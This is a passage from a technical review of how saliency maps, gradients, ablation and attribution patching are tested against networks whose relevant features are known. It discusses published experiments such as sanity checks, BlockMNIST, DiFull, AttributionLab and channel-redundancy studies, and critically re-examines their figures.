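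With more than two versions, the score also includes changes in the output that later reverse. Penzel and Denzler describe a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might give probabilities for "old" of 0.1, 0.35, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.1, falling again as the hair turns white because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the first and last images gives an effect of 0, although the output moved by 0.25 at every step. Integrated gradients would also miss this if hair colour were the only feature, because of completeness.

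### Cats, moles and toy animals

In their first experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary images, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The network trained on dark cats and light dogs classified 93.92% of images correctly when the colours matched its training set and 45.78% when they were reversed, so it relied on fur colour.

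For one photograph of a light-furred dog, darkening the fur changed the predictions of both biased networks, while darkening the background changed none. The scores for fur were 0.0109 and 0.0110 in the biased networks and 0.0099 in the unbiased one, so the score alone barely distinguished them. The difference was clearer over all the test images of dark-furred cats, where the scores were 0.0047 and 0.0031 in the biased networks and 0.0015 in the unbiased one.

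Penzel and Denzler check each score by shuffling the outputs 10,000 times and recomputing it, to see whether the changes follow the property or are random. Every result for the dog was statistically significant, including a background score of only 0.00006. The test can show that an effect is systematic, but not that it is large enough to matter.

They also compared the property score with attribution methods at predicting whether an edit would change the network's answer. For the attribution methods, they measured how much the heatmap changed between the original and edited images. On the network trained on dark cats, the property score was right in 84.27% of cases, single-patch occlusion in 67.70%, integrated gradients in 64.77% and Grad-CAM in 61.43%. On the unbiased network, all the methods were close to 85%. The comparison heavily favours the property score, which is computed from the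 same network outputs during the edit that determine whether the answer changes. The comparison doesn't show that the heatmaps were wrong about the pixels.

Penzel and Denzler ran two other experiments without an image editor. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear next to harmless moles, and a network can learn to associate the patches with harmlessness. They blended such patches into photographs of melanomas, gradually making the patches more opaque. The score was 0.00531 for a ResNet-18 trained on images with this bias and 0.00061 for one trained without patches. The biased network also began to classify melanomas as harmless. In the other experiment, they photographed three toy animals on a turntable and found that CLIP, a network that matches images with text, recognized them best from the side.

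Another experiment tracked networks over 100 epochs of training to distinguish young faces from old ones. The effect of greying the hair in one young person's photograph rose and fell repeatedly, even late in training. A DenseNet-121 classified the original photograph correctly after every epoch, so the changes in its reliance on hair colour could not be detected from its classification of that photograph.

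### What the editor has to get right

The edits isolate a property only if the editor changes nothing else that the classifier uses. An editor trained on ordinary photographs may have learned which properties occur together. If most dark dogs in its training data had floppy ears, an instruction to darken the fur might also make the ears floppy, and the score would include the effects of both changes. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge this limit, which follows from a theorem in causal inference that observations alone cannot in general determine the effects of interventions. Their editor was trained on artificial before-and-after pairs, which should help, and a person can inspect the edited images, but they still report some failed edits.

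Inspection won't catch every unrealistic edit, because a generative model can leave faint patterns that people overlook but a classifier responds to. An edit that looks realistic may therefore still be unlike the training images. The formula also assumes equal steps in the property, but equal steps in the guidance scale need not darken the fur by equal amounts. The method also requires someone to name the property in advance. It can confirm a suspicion about fur colour, whereas a saliency map, despite its faults, can draw attention to a region that nobody had thought to check.

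## Networks in which the important features are known

When a saliency map of a dog photograph highlights the grass, either the attribution is wrong or the network uses the grass. Removing the grass may not show which, because the edit itself can also change the network's output, and a network retrained without the grass can learn to use other features. Several groups have therefore built test cases in which they know in advance at least some of what the network can or cannot be using. If a method highlights pixels that the network cannot be using, the attribution is wrong.

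### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should at least change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 stages, from the class scores back to the first convolution. After each stage, they recomputed the map and measured its Spearman correlation with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

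The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed both when the network's layers were randomized and when it was trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation maps didn't change however many layers were randomized, so they can't help an engineer find a fault in the weights. After training on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

Guided backpropagation is the same as ordinary backpropagation, except that at ReLUs whose input was positive, it sets negative derivatives to zero instead of passing them back. If derivatives of 3 and −2 arrive at two such ReLUs, ordinary backpropagation passes back 3 and −2, while guided backpropagation passes back 3 and 0.

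The likely reason the maps don't change is easiest to see in a first layer with many random filters. A filter is active on a patch of the image only if the sum of its weights times the pixels is positive, so every active filter slightly resembles the patch. When the active filters are added together with positive multipliers, the resemblance accumulates and their random differences cancel, leaving a rough copy of the patch. In ordinary backpropagation the multipliers have both signs, so the copies largely cancel too. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive multipliers, so it redraws parts of the image almost regardless of what the later layers compute. In a theoretical analysis that Adebayo and colleagues cite, Nie, Zhang and Patel likewise found that the method seems to recover part of the input.

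Convolution alone can also produce convincing outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant across an evenly coloured area and changes at an edge, so a map can trace the outline of a bird even if the network has learned nothing about birds.

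For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the absolute values stayed correlated with the original map and the bird remained visible, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the image dominates the product. For example, suppose 80 of an image's 100 pixels are black, with a value of 0, and two linear networks have unrelated random weights. Gradient × input is zero at the black pixels in both networks. On average, the Spearman correlation between the two maps is then about 0.98 for absolute values and 0 for signed values.

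However, setting a black pixel to black has no effect in any network, so exact single-pixel ablation would give the same two correlations. A map that predicts ablation from a black baseline should therefore show the resemblance, even though it is a defect in a map of what the network has learned.

Passing the randomization test is weak evidence too, since a method that drew fresh random noise for every network would pass perfectly. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applied the test to a ResNet-18 and concluded only that its maps are sensitive to the weights, which is all the test can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) went further. It found little similarity between maps before and after randomization in a vision transformer, which is not convolutional, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

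The outcome also depends on the images. When an image contains a single object, that object is the only obvious thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one can easily produce similar maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The paper therefore found no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

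### A digit and a meaningless square

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they chose the feature that determines the label. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains a square with diagonals, regardless of the label. The blocks are stacked in random order.

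A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the whole null block to zero left the predicted label unchanged on almost every image, so their predictions evidently depended on the digit. Yet their input gradients highlighted the null block as well as the digit block.

The gradients of adversarially trained networks, however, highlighted only the digit. These networks learn from images that an algorithm has altered, within a small limit, to cause as many errors as possible.

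Shah and colleagues call the first result feature leakage. The digit is on top in some images and at the bottom in others, so the network has to be sensitive to strokes in both places, and the gradient includes this sensitivity even at the null block. To test this explanation, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and not the null block. They also tested whether the misplaced gradients were left over from the random initial weights, but found no correlation between the gradients before and after training.

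In a simpler version of the data, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other nine are 0. Standard networks with 10,000 hidden units classified every test input correctly, but their gradients were equally large at all five positions where the label could appear. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can separate such classes by the largest possible margin and still have gradients like these.

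Adversarial training may help because it penalizes sensitivity at the empty positions. Suppose the score is the sum of the first five numbers, and a positive score means label 1. An input with a single 1 scores 1. If an adversary lowers each number by 0.35, the limit in this experiment, the score falls to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and the label changes. A network that responds only at the position of the 1 would still score 0.65.

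In this simple version, leakage is the same difference between sensitivity and contribution as in example (a). Gradient × input is zero at the four empty positions, which matches ablation because setting them to a zero baseline changes nothing. In BlockMNIST the null block contains bright lines, so multiplying by the pixel values does not remove the leakage. Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad also highlighted the null block.

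Occlusion, which covers small patches and measures the change in the output, gave the same result. Since occlusion is itself a form of ablation, the planted answer about which features matter is probably less certain than it looks. Zeroing the null block showed that the label didn't depend on it, but the class score may have changed without changing the label. Covering part of the square can also leave a shape that looks more like a digit than the whole square does. The gradient may therefore be partly right about the score, but it would be wrong to conclude that the square decided the label.

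### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary images, where they had no planted answer. Their measure adapts ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, to compare the two ends of a ranking:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% of pixels − accuracy with the bottom k% of pixels

To measure each accuracy, they set all the other pixels to zero and trained a new network on the resulting images. A positive value means the pixels with large gradients were more informative than those with small ones. A random ranking gives zero on average.

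For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet-18 on ten broad classes of ImageNet photographs, the difference was negative when less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. With 20% kept, it was about −5 percentage points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception-v3 and 1 for VGG11. Adversarial training raised the difference to about 15 points in all three. A standard fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers had a positive difference at every percentage below 100%, so the failure was not universal.

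DiffROAR shares two weaknesses of ROAR. The retrained network may use different features from the original, and the result depends on whether a map is scattered or compact. The second weakness may explain part of the gap between standard and adversarial training. DiffROAR also does not account for redundancy, because if every pixel carries the same information, the difference it measures is zero for any ranking.

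The comparison does show that how trustworthy a gradient is depends on how the network was trained. This is of limited use for explaining an existing network, because adversarial training produces a different one, with lower accuracy on ordinary images.

### Grids with disconnected cells

Planting a feature in the data gives a known correct attribution only if the network learns to use that feature. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) avoids this problem by changing the architecture so that some pixels cannot affect the class score.

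They started from an existing test, the grid pointing game, which places four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid. It measures the share of the positive attribution for a class that falls in that class's cell:

L = positive attribution in the cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. But the class score depends on the whole grid. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score for the first breed, so a map that highlights both dogs could be correct.

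In their stricter version, DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutions separately and has its own classification layers. Removing any pixel from the other three cells has an effect of exactly zero, so any attribution there is an error. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class. They computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG11 and ResNet-18, using only photographs that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. (In a milder version, DiPart, pixels near the border of a cell can still influence the neighbouring cell's score. The results were similar.)

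The gradient methods did almost perfectly on DiFull, as expected, because the chain rule gives a gradient of zero wherever there is no connection. Grad-CAM, applied to the last convolutional layer, highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It gives each channel a single weight, so a channel that detects dogs' heads highlights every dog's head, including one in the cell that cannot affect the score. Ablation-CAM also highlighted both photographs for the same reason, even though the effect it measures comes entirely from the connected cell.

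The original grid test ranked the methods in the opposite order. Gradient methods applied at the input pixels placed positive attribution almost as often outside the correct cell as inside it, while Grad-CAM, applied at the last layer, did well. But when Rao and colleagues applied gradient × input and integrated gradients at that same layer, both methods did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from explaining only the end of the network, which is an easier task.

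Blurring the pixel maps also closed much of the gap. The rank correlation between the grid scores of integrated gradients at the pixels and those of Grad-CAM in the last layer rose from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suggest that blurring works because gradient × input adds up to the class score in a ReLU network without biases, so a local sum approximates what a region contributes. The positive and negative values of neighbouring pixels then cancel, much as they would if the whole region were removed.

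Blurring the gradient × input attributions helped on VGG11 but hardly at all on ResNet-18. Adding batch normalization to VGG11 removed the benefit. Rao and colleagues think that normalization makes the signs of the contributions nearly random by centring each layer's inputs around zero. They also think it moves the real evidence into the biases, which gradient × input leaves out.

DiFull can prove that an attribution map is wrong but not that it is right, because it checks only which cell the attribution falls in. A method could highlight the wall behind the dog instead of the dog and still get a perfect score, as long as the wall is in the right cell. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same three settings.

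### Weights set by hand

Knowing exactly which pixels a network uses requires writing the network rather than training it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did so in *AttributionLab* because a trained network may ignore evidence that its designers planted. To demonstrate this, they trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the edge objects. When shown only the central objects, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. Two training images are an extreme case, though, and a larger dataset could have varied the objects independently.

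Their main hand-built network names the most common colour in an image. It first needs to recognize exact brightness values, which ReLUs can do. For a whole number x,

above(i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference ReLU(above(N − 1) − above(N)) is then 1 only if x = N. A pixel has the target colour if its red, green and blue values all match, so the network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. Further convolutions count the matching pixels, and the count is the class score.

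The correct attribution follows from the design. Pixels of the winning colour raise its score, pixels of the other listed colours lower it after softmax, and background pixels have no effect. Zhang and colleagues scored each map by precision, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully the map covers those pixels. They combined the two into an F1 score, with 0.5 as the pass mark.

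This network is a harsh test for gradients because a detector's response drops from 1 to 0 if any of the three colour values changes by a single unit. The response therefore peaks sharply at the right colour and has no derivative there. With the usual convention that a ReLU has a slope of 0 at 0, gradient × input would give an orange pixel with values (255, 127, 0) an attribution of 382, although replacing the pixel with background lowers the count by 1. Zhang and colleagues did not test gradient × input on this network, but the example shows how much the design exaggerates the threshold error in example (c).

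Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20). Some of this improvement would occur even if the gradients were wrong. The method multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so with the right baseline every background pixel gets exactly zero. When the score ignores signs, these zeros alone guarantee perfect precision. The same multiplication can count against a method in a different test, as when it kept the bird visible after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled the weights.

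DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when Zhang and colleagues ignored signs. Grad-CAM passed for the winning colour when they smoothed the correct answer to allow for its coarse maps. Guided backpropagation had done poorly in tests with scrambled weights, but it ranked third of eight methods at finding the winning colour.

### Checking the removal tests

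When the important features are known, researchers can also check the tests used to evaluate attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues gave the colour network extra channels that respond to any colour outside its list and feed into the counting layers at random, to imitate a trained network's unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar images. Deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n all replaced pixels with black, which is not on the list. The researchers then compared each test's ranking of the eight attribution methods with the ranking by F1 score.

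The published Spearman correlations are lower with the unfamiliar-colour responses than without them. But the ranks printed in the appendix give quite different values when put into Spearman's formula:

| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, with the responses | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Published, without them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| From the printed ranks, with the responses | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
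| From the printed ranks, without them | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Both versions show a drop, but its cause is unclear. The F1 ranking treats only the winning colour as correct in one case and all the relevant pixels in the other. The deletion test ranked the eight methods identically in both cases, so its correlation changed only because the definition of the correct answer changed. The appendix also describes the second network as still susceptible to unfamiliar colours. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much unfamiliar inputs distort these tests.

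Deletion tests can distort results, as the design makes clear. A black pixel changes this network's output, so the deletion test correctly measures the effect of ablation with a black baseline, but the known answer is for a dark grey baseline. In a trained network, nobody knows which baseline value, if any, would correspond to that grey.

A second hand-built network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Removing a pixel always means turning it black, which the network was built to handle. The removal tests agreed almost perfectly with the known answer, with correlations of 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-n. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because Zhang and colleagues adapted the tests to count how often the output changed after one more removal. In this network, the output changes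 exactly when the removed pixel was white, so the tests effectively measured the known answer directly.

### From built cases to trained networks

Zhang and colleagues reason that if a method is claimed to work on a whole class of networks, one failure within that class refutes the claim, while success on one network does not prove that the method works on the others. This is logically sound, but most users need only a method that works on their own network. A failure on a hand-built network matters to them only if its cause is also present in theirs.

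The cause of Grad-CAM's error on the disconnected grid is often present in trained networks too. Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel in every network, although this does no harm in the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. Feature leakage probably carries over as well, since it appeared in trained networks and needs only an object that changes position between images, as most objects in photographs do. Integrated gradients should also still fail with the wrong baseline, because trained networks come without a documented background colour. Errors that depend on a detector switching off when the brightness changes by one unit are weak evidence about ordinary networks, because such a detector is a poorer model of a trained filter.

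The size of an attribution error in these tests generalizes to other networks and images less reliably than its cause. DiFull uses trained weights but changes how the network combines them, and BlockMNIST has a single moving object and one fixed distractor. Neither lets an engineer determine what fraction of the gradient on the grass behind a particular dog is leakage.

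## Channels that can replace one another

In an ordinary trained network, the usual way to check a gradient is to remove one part and run the network again. This check can also mislead when two channels carry the same evidence. The network may do well with one removed but fail with both removed, so removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

### Two worked examples

In the earlier example of min(a + b, 1) with a = b = 1, both gradients and both single-ablation effects are 0, but removing both channels lowers the score by 1. The gradients predict the effect of each single ablation exactly, but neither the gradients nor the single ablations show the effect of removing both channels.

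Gradients can also overstate the effect of removing a channel that has a substitute. Let the score be max(a, b), which a ReLU network can compute as b + ReLU(a − b), and let a = 1 and b = 0.9. The score equals the larger activation, so gradient × activation is 1 for a and 0 for b. But setting a to zero lowers the score only to 0.9, an effect of 0.1. The score falls with a until a reaches 0.9, and below that it equals b and no longer depends on a.

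| Score | Channel | Gradient × activation | Effect of removing it alone | Integrated gradients | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a + b, 1) | a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| min(a + b, 1) | b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(a, b) | a | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| max(a, b) | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

Removing both channels lowers the output by 1 in either example. Integrated gradients divide this drop fairly between the channels in the first example but assign b zero in the second. The integration path raises both channels from zero in proportion, so in the second example a stays larger than b throughout and receives all the attribution.

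The last column gives the drop that each channel causes when removed, averaged over the two possible orders of removal. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. In the second example, removing a causes a drop of 0.1 if b is still there and 1 if b has already been removed, which averages to 0.55. This average does account for the substitute, but ten channels have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice one has to sample them.

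Measuring every channel once and then deleting all those with no effect would delete both channels in the first example. Measuring again after each deletion avoids this mistake, because removing b has an effect of 1 once a is deleted.

### Small average effects and large effects on one class

Early ablation studies of convolutional networks found that most channels hardly matter alone. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* asked whether the exceptions are channels that respond to one class. It measured a channel's selectivity as

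selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the channel's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the others. A channel that is active for only one class scores 1, and a channel that is equally active for all classes scores 0. The Spearman correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095 in a fully connected digit network and −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The negative value came mostly from the early layers. The paper concluded that selective channels may not be necessary, and might even be harmful.

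The paper also described how training could create substitutes. A network trained with dropout can withstand the loss of some units by copying the same information into several, but it needs only enough copies to withstand losing the share that dropout removes. In digit-recognition networks trained with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, training accuracy barely fell until the share of ablated units passed the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorized random labels got worse much faster than networks trained on real labels. This fits the idea of a minimum number of copies, although the paper didn't look for the copies themselves.

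Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single ablations but measured accuracy for each class separately. They used an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. One channel in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 percentage points.

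Averaging over classes hides such losses, because a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. A small overall effect can therefore mean that a channel has a substitute, or that it has none but matters only to a few classes. In the last convolutional layer, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but removing any one of more than half of the channels reduced accuracy on some class by over 10 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found units that mattered to most classes, units that mattered to particular classes and units that did not matter at all.

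Picking the worst of 365 classes for each channel exaggerates the damage, since some class will always do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random mixtures of channels and again recording the worst-hit class. Removing single channels did more damage, so chance can't explain all of it.

These results also help explain the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that removing selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. A simple classifier using measures such as selectivity correctly predicted which class a channel's removal would hurt most in 38% to 39% of cases, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues tested the classifier on networks it had not been trained on.

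After losing one channel, a network can still use several others to recognize a class. Zhou and colleagues removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels made almost no difference. Choosing the channels and measuring the drop on the same images would inflate these figures somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap between chosen and random channels.

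Training also affects how much a class depends on single channels. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer, removing one of its channels did much less damage to the worst-hit class, but removing one from the previous layer did more. Batch normalization reduced the damage in every convolutional layer. A channel's small ablation effect may therefore reflect how the network was trained more than whether the feature it detects is useful.

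Neither study tested gradients, but their results suggest computing gradient × activation separately for each class to find which channels that class needs. A bed channel's score would be small if averaged over photographs of 365 kinds of place, for the same reason that removing the channel has little effect on overall accuracy.

### Heatmaps that work through other channels

Substitutes also complicate the tests of heatmaps. An insertion curve favours a heatmap if restoring its highest-ranked pixels quickly raises the label's probability. But the partial image may activate different channels from the ones that produced the label for the whole photograph. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting and propose a test for it in VGG16 and ResNet50:

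1. Run the network on the original photograph and record the probability of its top label.
2. Set to zero whichever channel in the last convolutional block lowers this probability most. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen to half its original value.
3. Compute the area A under the heatmap's insertion curve with the network intact.
4. Compute the area again with the selected channels at zero throughout, and call it A₋.

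Removing the channels cumulatively in step 2 helps to catch substitutes, because each choice takes the earlier removals into account. It can still fail when no single removal has any effect, as in min(a + b, 1), because the procedure then has no reason to choose either channel. The result of the test is the ratio

ρ = A₋ / A

A ratio of 0.4 means that 40% of the insertion score remains without the selected channels. A ratio near 1 means that the score hardly depends on them. The table gives averages over 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

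| Map | VGG16, insertion area | VGG16, ρ | ResNet50, insertion area | ResNet50, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| Saliency map | 0.210 | 0.339 | 0.257 | 0.350 |
| Map optimized for insertion | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |

As a control, Zhang and McMillan removed the same number of channels from VGG16 at random. Grad-CAM's ratio was 0.994, and the other maps averaged about 0.995. The choice of channels therefore matters far more than their number. This is a weak control, though, because many random channels are probably almost inactive on any one photograph. Random channels with similar activations would be a stricter control.

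The saliency map's insertion area is less than half of Grad-CAM's, so it identifies much less of what the network's output depends on. Its lower ratio therefore doesn't make it a better explanation than Grad-CAM.

The low ratios also follow partly from how the test selects channels. An insertion curve ends with the original photograph, and removing the selected channels halves that photograph's probability by design. Any map that leads back to the original channels should therefore have a ratio somewhat below 0.5. When Zhang and McMillan stopped removing channels at 75% of the original probability, Grad-CAM's ratio on VGG16 rose to 0.522, and when they stopped at 25%, it fell to 0.246. The test is therefore better at detecting unusual maps than at ranking ordinary ones.

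The optimized map is unusual because it has by far the highest insertion score, yet about 80% of that score remains without the channels that supported the original label. Zhang and McMillan made the map by adjusting a set of masks until the partial images scored as high as possible for the label, then averaging the masks into one ranking. They also ran the optimizer on an all-black image, targeting each of 999 other labels in turn. It produced the target label in 94.7% of cases on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50, so the masks could evidently create evidence for a class from an image that contained none.

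This is good evidence that a high insertion score doesn't guarantee a faithful map, but the ratio alone can't show that other channels replaced the original ones. Suppose a label's score before softmax is 3 higher than its only rival's on the original photograph, for a probability of 0.95, and removing the selected channels reduces that lead by 3.1, which halves the probability. If an optimized partial image has a lead of 10, losing the same 3.1 still leaves a probability of 0.999. The ratio would be close to 1, although the original channels contributed as much as before. The optimizer maximizes the score before softmax, so this could explain part of the result. Measuring the drop in that score instead of the probability would show how much.

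Zhang and McMillan also tried to prevent rerouting with a filter that, during optimization, blocks any change that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the original photograph. With this filter, the ratio fell to 0.360 on VGG16 and 0.422 on ResNet50. The insertion areas were 0.512 and 0.590, still above Grad-CAM's.

### Finding channels that contribute together

One could also look for groups of channels from the start and remove each group as a whole. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) does this in ResNet-50 with a gradient-based method called CODEC ("contribution decomposition").

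They first compute how much each hidden unit contributed to the score of the image's top label, using integrated gradients with ten steps. Their formula for a hidden unit is the same as the one for conductance. They sum the contributions over the positions in a channel and keep the positive ones. Doing this for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images gives a table with one row per image and one column per channel.

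They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each row from a few recurring patterns. If c is the list of channel contributions for one image, the autoencoder approximates it as

c ≈ D × z

Each column of D is a pattern of channels, called a mode, and z lists how strongly each mode is present in the image. A threshold sets weak entries of z to zero, so only a few modes describe any one image. Contributions rebuilt from these modes accounted for 85% of the variation on average. Some modes correspond to recognizable parts of objects. Two modes that were often present in images of violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes.

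To test whether the modes matter, Melander and colleagues chose the mode most closely correlated with a class, set its highest-weighted channels to zero, and compared accuracy on that class with accuracy on another class chosen at random. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the "black widow" spider class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. When they kept only these channels, the network could recognize almost nothing but black widows.

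Melander and colleagues repeated the procedure with modes computed from activations. Contribution modes were more class-specific. With them, removing fewer channels was enough to stop the network from recognizing the target class, and this did less damage to other classes. This is probably because a channel can respond strongly to a photograph but lower the label's score, and activations alone can't distinguish it from a channel that raises the score. They also found that ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks.

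The comparison is fair to both kinds of mode, but it does not show how much the autoencoder adds. Melander and colleagues compared their modes with activation modes and random classes, but not with the simpler method of removing the channels with the highest average contribution to a class. The two methods would choose partly different channels, since the mode for pandas had a correlation of 0.6 with the average contributions on panda images. The researchers also found the modes and tested the removals on the same images, which may make both kinds of mode look more specific than they would on new ones.

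Removing a whole mode accounts for substitute channels only if the mode includes them. In the example with min(a + b, 1), both channels have a contribution of 0.5, so a mode can include both, and removing it lowers the score by 1. In the example with max(a, b), channel b has a contribution of zero. If b is always slightly smaller than a, no mode will include it, and removing the mode that contains a will lower the score only slightly because b replaces a.

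Melander and colleagues obtained weaker results on ViT-B, a vision transformer. Contribution modes were still more specific than activation modes. Removing activation modes from the main stream of features in the deeper half of the network even harmed other classes more than the target class. Removing all the attention or all the fully connected units in one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because a skip connection carries the features from earlier blocks around the removed part.

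### Gradients and redundancy in transformers

The effect of redundancy is easier to measure in small transformers, which have few enough parts to remove each one and then several together. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained transformers with 16 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a sequence, and four fully connected blocks. Some networks learned to reverse lists of numbers and others to sort them. Ye ranked the 20 parts by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights and compared this ranking with the drop in accuracy from replacing each part's output with its average.

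The Spearman correlation was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. The sorting correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across training runs. Replacing the outputs with zero instead of the average gave similar correlations, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

Ye attributes the poor result for sorting to redundancy. Many heads in the second layer ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation. Removing these overvalued heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares the whole group with a single head. Ye's counts give about 3.5 overvalued heads per training run, so their separate effects would add up to about 11 points. The joint damage is about four times that sum, which is still strong evidence that the heads can replace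 one another.

The gradient ranked these channels as important, and the network did need them as a group. As with a in max(a, b), the gradient overestimated the effect of removing one channel but better indicated how much the network needed the whole group.

Redundancy may not be the only cause of the low correlation. Ye used the size of the weight gradient, which, unlike gradient × activation, doesn't include the activation. The gradients were also more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last, where many heads were more important by ablation than by gradient size. Differences in scale between layers similarly affected the raw Taylor score in VGG-16. Correlations computed within each layer would show how much of the low correlation comes from these differences in scale.

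### A second-order correction

Research on language models often replaces an activation with its value from a second, slightly different input, such as the same sentence with two names exchanged. This is activation patching, an ablation with a realistic baseline. Attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient. If M is the output, a is the activation and δ is the difference between its two values, the estimate is

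M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

With δ = −a, the replacement value is zero and the estimate is gradient × activation with its sign reversed. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ × δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. For M = a² at a = 1 and δ = −1, the gradient predicts a change of −2 and the correction adds 1, which gives the exact change of −1. The correction can be computed without the whole matrix, because one additional backward pass gives the product Hδ.

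When the change is large, even the corrected estimate can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide δ into K equal steps and apply the formula at each one. The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
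|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |

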